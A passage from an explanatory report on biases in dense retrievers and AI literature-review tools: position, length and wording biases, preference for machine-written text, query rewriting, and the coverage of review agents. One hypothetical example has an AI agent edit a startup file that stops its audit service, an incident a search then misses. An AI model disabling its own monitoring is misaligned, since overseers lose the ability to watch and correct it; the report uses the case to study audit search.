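| Position | Answer at the beginning | Answer at the end |
| Literal match | Name spelled as in the question ("Seyhun") | Another form of the name ("Houshang Seyhoun") |
| Repetition | Answer plus two sentences that repeat the name | Answer plus two sentences that don't |

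Both versions contain the answer, but the retrievers tended to give the first one a higher score in all four tests.

Fayyaz and colleagues checked this with a paired t-test. For each question, they subtracted the second version's score from the first's. If d̄ is the average difference, s the standard deviation of the differences and n the number of questions, then:

t = d̄ / (s/√n)

Comparing two versions for the same question removes the effect of some questions being easier than others. If the average difference over 250 questions is 0.02 and the standard deviation of the differences is 0.1, t is 0.02/(0.1/√250) = 3.2. With that many questions, chance alone would produce a t beyond 1.97 in either direction less than 5 percent of the time. In the literal-match test, t was 16.6 for Dragon+, one of the best retrievers in the study.

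A large t shows that a preference is consistent, but even a tiny advantage would produce one if it appeared for nearly every question. These results therefore can't show how many documents would drop out of a real search.

These preferences can be useful. A text that contains only the answer is arguably a better result than a long article, and exact matching helps to distinguish people with similar names. The preference for short texts does harm when a short text without the answer outranks a long one that has it. An earlier section explained that long texts tend to have similar embeddings, but a question about one fact is still often closest to a short text on that fact, because unrelated sentences in a long text dilute its embedding.

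The researchers examined 60 failed searches and found that a long document was a problem in 33, a literal match in 11, repetition in 6 and position in 2. They call these findings preliminary, but length and wording seem to have mattered more than position in that collection.

### All the biases at once

In a final test, Fayyaz and colleagues combined the biases in 250 pairs of documents. One document in each pair was short and repeated the name in the question but didn't answer it. The other had the answer in the middle of eight unrelated sentences. Six dense retrievers scored the document with the answer higher in only 0.4 to 2.4 percent of pairs. ColBERT, which keeps a separate vector for each token instead of pooling them, did so in 7.6 percent, and the larger ReasonIR-8B did so in 8.0 percent.

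The researchers built this test to be hard. Few real documents consist almost entirely of unrelated text, and a real search returns several results, so a reviewer might see both documents. Most of the retrievers also date from 2021 to 2023, but ReasonIR, from 2025, has the same weakness.

They then gave documents to two language models and asked the questions. GPT-4o was right 93.6 percent of the time when it had the document that held the answer. When the models had the short document that lacked it, they did about as well as with no document, or slightly worse, because they sometimes replied that the document didn't contain the information. The researchers also tested a version of the short document with a false answer added. The six dense retrievers preferred this version in at least 98.8 percent of pairs, and accuracy was 34 percent worse than with no document.

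The 34 percent drop therefore measures the harm from false information that ranks first, not the harm from a missing document. If the right document is merely missing, a reviewer *should* reply that the results don't contain the answer.

### Reduced bias or noisier scores

Many search systems have a language model rewrite the query before searching. In *Masking or Mitigating?*, Goyal, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) tested whether this reduces the four biases. They ran six older retrievers on 200 of the document pairs for each bias, giving 24 combinations of retriever and bias. They compared simple rewording with two methods in which a language model writes an imaginary document that answers the query. *HyDE* searches with this document instead of the query, and *Query2Doc* adds it to the query.

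| Query | Average size of t | Significant biases, out of 24 | Correct on the combined test (COCO-DR retriever) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 8.72 | 21 | 2.0% |
| Reworded | 4.02 | 13 | 3.6% |
| Query2Doc | 6.15 | 16 | 18.0% |
| HyDE | 6.95 | 20 | 20.0% |

COCO-DR improved the most. Two other retrievers, RetroMAE and Contriever, stayed at or below 4 percent with all of these methods.

Rewording seems to work best when measured by t, but it hardly helps on the combined test. This may be because t falls when the scores get noisier, even if the average preference stays the same. For example, if 200 pairs have an average difference of 0.05 and a standard deviation of 0.1, t is 7.1. If rewording adds enough noise to double the standard deviation, t falls to 3.5.

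Goyal and colleagues measured how strongly the retrievers' scores correlated with each property, to check whether rewording reduced the biases or only made the scores noisier. Rewording raised the correlation with the answer's position by 373 percent, from a low base of 0.11, and roughly doubled the correlation with repetition. It lowered the correlation with document length by only 10 percent. These results support their conclusion that rewording partly hides the biases. HyDE and Query2Doc reduced some of the biases, lowering the correlation with length by about half and the correlation with shared wording by 20 and 36 percent, but both made the retrievers more sensitive to repetition.

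The highest score on the combined test, 26 percent, came from a version of HyDE that first trained the language model on the article the test documents were taken from. A reviewer could use this version only if they already knew which article to look for, and then they wouldn't need to search for it.

Goyal and colleagues suggest that position bias is already part of the document's embedding. If so, rewriting the query can't remove it, and the retriever has to change.

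### Current models, keyword search and rerankers

Newer embedding models still have position bias, especially with long documents. Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Position-Aware Heterogeneous Information Retrieval Benchmark*, tested ten models on questions whose answers lay anywhere in a document. They scored the rankings from 0 to 100, with higher scores when the right document appeared nearer the top of the first ten results. They also divided the questions into 20 groups by the position of the answer and calculated a sensitivity index:

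sensitivity = 1 - (worst group's score / best group's score)

An index of 0 means that position makes no difference. The table compares the shortest documents with the longest:

| Model | Score, up to 512 tokens | Score, about 1,500 to 2,000 tokens | Sensitivity, short | Sensitivity, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-Embed-Nemotron-8B | 75.8 | 52.3 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 72.7 | 53.9 | 0.12 | 0.34 |
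| NV-Embed-v2 | 70.5 | 16.3 | 0.19 | 0.81 |
| BGE-M3 | 57.2 | 29.7 | 0.30 | 0.44 |
| Average of ten models | 68.8 | 41.2 | 0.18 | 0.41 |

Most models ranked texts higher when the answer was near the beginning, while NV-Embed-v2 ranked them higher when it was near the end. CaseLaw uses Qwen3-Embedding-8B on texts of a few hundred words, so position probably matters little there. Position bias is more likely to affect a system that embeds whole agent logs.

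These results suggest splitting long documents into passages of up to 512 tokens and embedding each one separately, though Zeng and colleagues compared different documents at each length and didn't test splitting. Splitting can also separate a sentence from the context it needs, such as a heading that names the agent.

Two older kinds of search tool are much less sensitive to position. BM25, a standard form of keyword search, ranks documents by the words they share with the query and ignores where those words appear. A *reranker* is a neural network that reads the query and a document together and scores the match. *Benchmarking the Myopic Trap* (2025) compared them with embedding models on web passages of 500 to 1,024 words, using the same kind of 0-to-100 score:

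| Method | Answer in first third | Middle third | Last third |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 89.6 | 89.6 | 88.8 |
| OpenAI text-embedding-3-large | 86.1 | 83.8 | 82.1 |
| BGE-M3 embeddings | 88.6 | 84.8 | 80.4 |
| ColBERTv2 | 88.7 | 77.8 | 64.3 |
| BGE reranker | 95.2 | 95.2 | 94.7 |

The reranker and ColBERT ran on a smaller set of questions, so the trend within each row is more informative than differences between rows. BM25's high scores may also overstate its performance, because a language model wrote the questions after reading the passages, and they probably share more words with the answers than a reviewer's questions would.

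Rerankers are too slow to run on a whole collection, so they usually reorder only the top results of a faster search. If that search returns 100 candidates and the right document ranks 150th, the reranker never scores it.

Mixed search, which merges the results of keyword and embedding searches, can help with this first step. If each search missed 30 percent of the relevant documents and their misses were unrelated, the merged results would miss only 9 percent. The misses probably overlap more than this, because both searches do worse when the document and the query use different words.

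Retraining can reduce position bias in the retriever itself. In *Is Position Bias in Dense Retrievers Built In—or Learned from Data?*, Yu, Han and Park (2026) trained eight language models as retrievers on questions answered at the beginning, in the middle or at the end of Wikipedia articles, or on an even mix of the three. Each model came to favor the position where its training answers had been, and the even mix reduced sensitivity to position by 56 to 87 percent. ModernBERT-base had a sensitivity of 0.43 after training on answers at the beginning and 0.09 after training on the even mix, and its average search score also improved.

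This is strong evidence that training data can create position bias. In MS MARCO, which many developers train on, most answers appear near the beginning of the text. But Yu and colleagues used only about 41,000 questions per model, so their results don't show how well the remedy would work on a commercial model already trained on hundreds of millions of pairs.

These tests of newer models and other search methods measure the effects of position and length, so they don't show whether the newer models are still biased toward repeated names and exact wording.

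### The last passage of a long report

These effects combine in a hypothetical search where a reviewer asks whether any of a company's AI agents has ever turned off its own monitoring. One has, but the only record is an incident report about a failed database update. The last of the report's 20 passages mentions that the agent edited a startup file and that the audit service then stopped for 40 minutes.

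This passage has a cosine similarity of 0.60 to the query. It would have 0.85 if it used the query's own words. The other 19 passages have 0.30 each, and any two passages in the report have a similarity of 0.60 to each other. The report's embedding is a weighted average of its passages, with 20 percent of the weight on the first, 2 percent on the last and the rest spread evenly. The similarity between the query and the report is then:

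| What the software embeds | Query's own words | Different words |
|---|---|---|
| Whole report, decisive passage first | 0.52 | 0.45 |
| Whole report, decisive passage last | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| Each passage separately (best match) | 0.85 | 0.60 |

The search returns ten texts, and the tenth has a similarity of 0.50. All ten are short policies and training notes that discuss turning off monitoring but don't report a case of it. The report, embedded as a whole, would make the top ten only if the decisive passage came first and used the query's words. If the software embeds each passage separately, the search finds the decisive one even if it comes later or uses different words.

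A reranker wouldn't help if it were given only these ten texts. A keyword search for "monitoring" and "turned off" would probably miss the report too, but searches for related words such as "audit" and "logging" could find it.

An AI reviewer reads the ten texts and writes, "There is no evidence that any agent has turned off its monitoring," with ten citations. This correctly describes the texts but is wrong about the company. Someone who checks the citations will find that all are relevant and none describes an incident. CaseLaw's rule of sending unmatched posts to a human wouldn't catch this error, because the search did find close matches.

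Human checks may not catch it either. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) reviews studies of how people read agents' logs. In one, developers described their oversight as spot-checking. In another, an interface designed to help people find errors raised their confidence more than their accuracy.

### What an empty search is worth

How much a search that finds nothing should reassure a reviewer depends on its *recall*, the chance that it finds a relevant document if there is one. If p is the probability before the search that such an incident is on record, and r is the recall, then the probability after finding nothing is:

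p(1 - r) / (1 - pr)

If p is 20 percent, the probability falls to about 1 percent with 95 percent recall, to 9 percent with 60 percent recall, and only to 18 percent with 10 percent recall.

A reviewer can estimate recall by searching for known incidents, using test questions that are worded differently from the reports and whose answers come from all parts of the reports. If the search finds 27 of 30 known reports, recall is about 90 percent, although with so few tests the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 74 to 97 percent. When a search finds no incidents, the reviewer can state exactly what it covered, as in "none of the top ten results for three queries describes an incident", which is a weaker but more accurate claim than "there is no evidence".

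When a mistake would be serious, a language model can read every document instead. *Insights Generator* (Manglik, Kalmath and colleagues, 2026) describes a Scale AI system that finds patterns in large collections of agents' logs. The system's own AI agents can run a combined keyword and embedding search, but it doesn't confirm a pattern from search results alone. Some agents read a sample of the logs and propose patterns. Others test each pattern against all the logs, report how common it is and label it confirmed, refuted or inconclusive.

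Human experts who used the system's reports to improve an agent raised its performance by 30.4 percentage points, compared with 16.2 points for the best alternative. This shows that the reports help people fix agents, but it doesn't measure how often the system misses a rare incident. The system can also overlook a pattern that never appears in the sample, because none of its agents would test for it.

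The reviewer in the example already has a specific question, so a language model could check every incident report for an answer. This would take more compute than a search, and the model could still misread a report, but no report would be left out because of its embedding.

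## Literature synthesis and the preference for machine-written text

An automated literature review may embed, cluster, search and summarize papers. Artifacts can enter at several of these steps, but the reader sees only the finished prose.

### From thousands of papers to three keywords

Zou, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Real Deep Research for AI, Robotics and Beyond*, describe a system that writes surveys of a field in five steps:

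1. **Collection.** Software gathers papers from conferences such as NeurIPS, ICLR and ACL, and a language model keeps those on the chosen field. For foundation models (large general-purpose models, including language models), this left 4,424 papers from 2024 onward.
2. **Extraction.** A language model describes each paper under set headings, such as its input data or training objective.
3. **Clustering.** NV-Embed-v2 embeds the text, and software sorts the papers into clusters.
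4. **Keywords.** A language model reads 50 random papers from each cluster and reduces them all to three keywords.
5. **Writing.** OpenAI's o3 turns the keywords from all the clusters into a survey with categories and subcategories, and the system adds relevant citations.

Extraction could remove much of the authors' style, as Clio's summaries do. But the prompt for the last step describes the papers as clustered by their abstracts, so at least some of the surveys seem to skip extraction.

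Suppose a field has essays and experimental reports on how to oversee AI agents, and format outweighs topic in the embeddings:

| Step | Essays on oversight | Experimental reports on oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Clustering | Join essays on policy | Join reports on benchmarks |
| Keywords | Governance, accountability, human oversight | Agent benchmarks, tool use, monitoring |
| Survey | A category on governing agents | A category on evaluating agents |

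After clustering, an analyst could still find the problem by checking the format of each cluster's papers. But o3 receives only the keywords, which no longer contain that information, so the survey would present a split by format as two fields of research. Its citations would look right because each cited paper does concern the category it appears under.

Small subjects can also be lost at the keyword step. If 20 of the 400 papers in a cluster are about one subject, a sample of 50 will contain two or three of them on average, which is probably too few for the subject to become one of the three keywords. The published survey of foundation models has a category for safety, alignment and ethics but no row for interpretability. A reader can't tell whether the software filtered out papers on interpretability, scattered them across clusters or lost them at the keyword step.

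Zou and colleagues asked experts to compare their surveys in pairs with maps of the same fields written by commercial chatbots. Their system had an average rank of 1.30, and the best chatbot had 2.75. The experts judged quality and accuracy, but nobody measured how much of the literature the surveys covered. In a separate clustering test, the embeddings grouped news articles by topic with 84.9 percent accuracy, but sorted posts into 20 newsgroups with only 52.9 percent accuracy.

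### Two versions of every passage

Many review tools search for papers instead of clustering a fixed collection, and those that use a dense retriever may favor some kinds of writing. In *Neural Retrievers are Biased Towards LLM-Generated Content*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2023) were the first to report that such retrievers tend to rank machine-written text above human-written text with the same content. They had the language model Llama 2 rewrite every passage in SciFact, a collection of scientific abstracts, and NQ320K, a collection of Wikipedia passages. In a sample of 50 pairs from each collection, human judges found the two versions equally relevant to the query in at least 98 percent of cases.

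The researchers then searched the human and machine versions together. They scored each source separately and calculated:

relative difference = (human score - machine score) / average of the two scores

A negative value means that the retriever favored machine text. For the top result on SciFact, the scores were:

| Method | Human version | Machine version | Relative difference |
|---|---|---|---|
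| BM25 (keyword search) | 26.7 | 21.0 | +23.9% |
| Contriever | 24.0 | 31.0 | -25.5% |
| ANCE | 15.3 | 24.7 | -47.0% |
| BM25, then the monoT5 reranker | 19.7 | 39.7 | -67.3% |

Contriever's top result was a relevant machine-written abstract for 31 percent of queries and a relevant human-written one for 24 percent. Over the top five results, the relative difference shrank to 5.5 percent in favor of machine text, because both versions of an abstract often appeared. Rerankers, which are less sensitive than embeddings to where an answer appears, favored machine text more strongly.

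Dai and colleagues suggested that retrievers and language models might favor the same text because they have similar architectures and training. They also found that the machine versions had lower *perplexity*, which measures how hard a text is for a language model to predict:

perplexity = exp( -(1/n) Σ log p(tokenᵢ) )

Here n is the number of tokens and p is the probability the model gives to each one. Fluent, conventional wording has low perplexity.

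Wang, Dai and colleagues (2025) argued in *Perplexity Trap* that low perplexity causes the preference for machine-written text. They had Llama 2 rewrite documents with different amounts of randomness in its word choice. Less random rewrites had lower average perplexity and got higher average scores from ANCE, with correlations below -0.8 on three collections.

They also estimated perplexity's causal effect on retrieval scores, using each text's source, human or machine, to isolate differences in perplexity. The effect was significantly negative in 10 of 18 combinations of retriever and collection, but in only one of six on SCIDOCS, a collection of scientific papers. Even the significant results are weak evidence that perplexity is the cause, because the estimate is essentially the gap in scores between the two sources divided by their gap in perplexity. It would be negative whenever a retriever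 preferred machine text, even if some other feature of the text explained the preference.

### Before and after training on MS MARCO

All the dense retrievers in the 2023 experiments had learned from MS MARCO, a large set of search queries paired with web passages that people had marked as relevant. Xion and Nejdl (2026), in *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval*, therefore tested four retrievers before and after this training, using the same two collections. The "before" versions had already had contrastive training, but on pairs that needed no human relevance labels. The relative differences for the top result were:

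| Retriever | SciFact, before | SciFact, after | NQ320K, before | NQ320K, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | +19.9% | -25.5% | +17.7% | -22.6% |
| E5 | -117.2% | -37.7% | +51.0% | -17.2% |
| AugTriever Hybrid-TQGen+ | -11.3% | -75.9% | -95.6% | +7.4% |
| AugTriever Hybrid-All | +8.4% | -71.4% | -91.3% | -5.3% |

Before training on MS MARCO, the retrievers had four values favoring human text and four favoring machine text. Afterward, seven of the eight favored machine text. The architecture didn't change, which is strong evidence that the preference doesn't come from it.

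Xion and Nejdl call the shift toward machine text consistent, but three of the eight values moved the other way. Some of the large percentages also rest on few queries, because training made three of the retrievers much worse. After training, Hybrid-TQGen+ put a relevant human version first for 3.0 percent of the 300 SciFact queries (about 9) and a relevant machine version first for 6.7 percent (about 20). Contriever gives the clearest result, since its preference reversed on both collections and it remained a good retriever.

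A retriever's training data clearly matters. Contriever's relative difference was +96.4 percent when Xion and Nejdl trained it on the human version of NQ320K and -49.7 percent when they trained it on the machine version.

They also tested the perplexity explanation by checking whether a retriever gave the higher score to whichever version was more predictable to its own network. Retrievers did so close to 50 percent of the time, as expected by chance, and Contriever did so only 42.2 percent of the time on SciFact before training on MS MARCO. To measure perplexity, they attached the word-predicting part of BERT to each trained retriever. These measurements may be noisy because the two parts hadn't been trained together.

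### Cues in the relevance labels

Huang, Bi and colleagues (2026) ran a larger comparison of 13 retrievers on 14 collections in *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text*. Their score is the share of the top five places held by human text minus the share held by machine text, with higher places given more weight. The score would be -0.28 if a machine passage ranked first and every human passage ranked directly below its machine version.

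All five retrievers trained mainly on relevance labels favored machine text on all 14 collections, with scores from -0.01 to -0.34 (negative scores indicate a preference for machine text). On SCIDOCS, the scores were between -0.04 and -0.07. Results were mixed for five general-purpose embedding models and for three retrievers trained without relevance labels. After Huang and colleagues trained those three on MS MARCO, 34 of the retrievers' 42 scores moved toward machine text and 38 ended up negative.

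The machine versions were often shorter than the human ones, and Fayyaz and colleagues had found a preference for short texts, so length could have affected the results. But the five retrievers still favored machine text after Huang and colleagues lengthened it.

They trace the preference to the relevance labels in MS MARCO. Passages that people had marked as relevant had lower perplexity and slightly more specific vocabulary than the rest of the collection. Machine text differs from human text in the same two ways. A retriever that learns to favor these properties because they predict relevance will therefore also favor machine text.

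Perplexity and vocabulary are just two examples of such cues, and neither explains much alone. Across 57.6 million query-document pairs, the correlation between perplexity and retrieval scores was at most 0.033 in absolute value, or about 0.1 percent of the variance.

Two experiments support the broader explanation. In one, Huang and colleagues changed the wrong partners used in training. When the wrong partners were passages marked as relevant to other queries, they had surface cues similar to those of the right partners, and the average preference was only -0.023. When the wrong partners came from the rest of the collection, the average preference was -0.109. However, the retriever with the weaker preference was also less accurate.

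The other method takes the average difference between the embeddings of machine-written and human-written versions of the same passages and removes that direction from every embedding. This reduced the preference for machine-written text to between 10 and 67 percent of its original size, depending on the retriever. Like LEACE, it needs labeled examples, in this case 1,100 pairs of passages.

Valentini, Altszyler and Fajcik (2026), in *Do Neural Retrievers Prefer Certain Documents?*, show directly that a retriever can learn an irrelevant cue. They added the characters "[X]" to 90 percent of the relevant documents in a training set and 10 percent of the others. The retrievers trained on this set ranked relevant documents lower if they lacked the mark, while keyword search did not.

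The evidence points more to training data than to architecture or perplexity alone as the cause of this preference. Predictable wording may still contribute as one of the cues retrievers learn from relevance labels. But these labels can't be the whole cause, because E5 strongly favored machine text on SciFact before it was trained on any. Huang and colleagues also describe them as a plausible contributor but not the only cause.

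### Polished papers and informal posts

None of these studies used AI safety research. A review of that field would normally find one version of each paper, so a polished paper would be ranked against other papers, which differ in content as well as wording. The preference could then change their order only when two papers were about equally relevant. Light editing by an AI tool probably also changes a text less than a complete rewrite.

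The effect is therefore probably small for a tool that reads dozens of results, though it depends on the retriever. It could matter more for a tool that cites only the top few results, or if reviewers repeatedly relied on the same retriever.

AI polishing could also affect clusters. Huang and colleagues found that the shift from human to machine text pointed in a similar direction across collections. In the earlier dialect example, a shared direction allowed k-means to split messages by dialect. A collection on one narrow subject might likewise split into polished and unpolished papers, though nobody seems to have tested this.

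A language model that writes the review can have the opposite bias. *Evaluation of Attribution Bias in Generator-Aware Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models* reports that models told who wrote each source can favor sources labeled as human-written. Adding this information changed the quality of their attributions by 3 to 18 percent.

Ideas that appear only in informal posts face a more basic problem, because they may never be collected. The dataset for Real Deep Research contains only conference papers, so changing its embeddings would not add an argument made only on the Alignment Forum. In Kirchner and colleagues' map, most of the theoretical work came from that forum.

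Web search tools can reach such posts but may rank them low. Valentini and colleagues trained a classifier to predict, from a document's embedding alone, whether people had marked the document as relevant to any query. They then checked how highly three retrievers, including NV-Embed-v2, ranked each document for queries it was relevant to. Documents with low predicted relevance were harder to find in most collections. The pattern also held for matched pairs of Wikipedia paragraphs, where keyword search showed a much smaller gap.

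Low-scoring Wikipedia paragraphs tended to be short and to depend on missing context, as many forum replies probably do. Among Stack Exchange answers, theoretical explanations scored high and practical step-by-step guides scored low. A long conceptual post might therefore score higher than a short comment containing the same idea. The link between predicted relevance and ranking was weak on scientific collections, so these results provide little evidence about differences among papers.

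### How much AI review tools find

Direct tests show that AI review tools miss many relevant papers, whatever the reason. In *TaxoBench*, Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) tested seven "deep research" agents, which search the web and write a report, on the topics of 72 highly cited surveys on language models. The best agent found 20.9 percent of the papers in the experts' reference sets. In a later test of three newer agents, the best found 25.1 percent.

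Missing three-quarters of the papers that experts included is a serious gap, even though an expert's list isn't the only reasonable one and some of the other papers the agents found may have been good choices. Lack of access probably doesn't explain most of the gap, since much research on language models is free to read.

In other fields, access can be the main obstacle. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues, 2026) tested how well five tools could find articles containing the phrase "Spanish plume", the name of a European weather pattern. A published review had found 102. The best tool found 42, and the five together named 57. With a university library login, one coding agent went from 42 articles to 82 and another from 15 to 79. The task was to find an exact phrase, so it doesn't test how embeddings rank texts.

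The tools also had trouble classifying and synthesizing the articles. Given all 102 articles, three tools correctly identified the 18 that discussed the weather pattern in depth. But they also put between 40 and 79 percent of the articles that mentioned it only in passing in that group, which would make a subject look better studied than it is. Two experts found the tools' syntheses largely accurate but not insightful. One synthesis included a claim of "absolute consensus", although the prompt had forbidden claims of consensus that the sources didn't demonstrate.

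### Searching in several rounds

An agent can recover some of what a single search misses. *AI for Auto-Research* (2026), a guide to such tools, describes agents that explore the literature repeatedly and tools that follow citations between papers. If a first search for "AI control" finds a paper that uses the phrase "untrusted monitoring", the agent can search for that phrase next. It can also follow the paper's references to a forum post whose embedding was far from that of the original query.

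The available comparisons suggest that extra rounds of search help. *SciNet* (2026) tests how well systems find papers by their role in a field, and deep research systems did better on it than models with ordinary web search. But even the best results included only 1.47 percent of the most novel papers and 4.71 percent of the most disruptive ones. The systems also differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the extra rounds.

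Results also vary from run to run. In *Self-prompting and cross-model consensus enable reproducible data extraction from scientific literature* (2026), seven agents searched five times each for older studies of a heart protein. The best agent found about half of the experts' references on average, with individual runs ranging from 37 to 74 percent. *The Prompt Engineering Report Distilled* (2025) found that combining several runs roughly doubled the number of papers retrieved.

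Combining different tools has limited benefit because they tend to miss the same papers. The five tools in the weather test named 57 articles between them, but would have found about 78 if they had missed articles independently. The true total may be higher than 57 because one tool counted 19 articles that it didn't name.

Agreement between tools is also weak evidence that a review is right. When Zhang and colleagues gave language models the experts' papers to organize, the models' groupings agreed with one another (adjusted Rand index of 0.46) more than two human annotators' groupings did (0.23).

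No published coverage test seems to use AI safety research. Researchers could take an expert reading list that includes both papers and forum posts, run each tool several times, and count how many of each it finds. The tools would have to list every source they used. Polishing half of the papers with a language model, then repeating the test with only the other half polished, would show whether the wording changed which papers a tool found.
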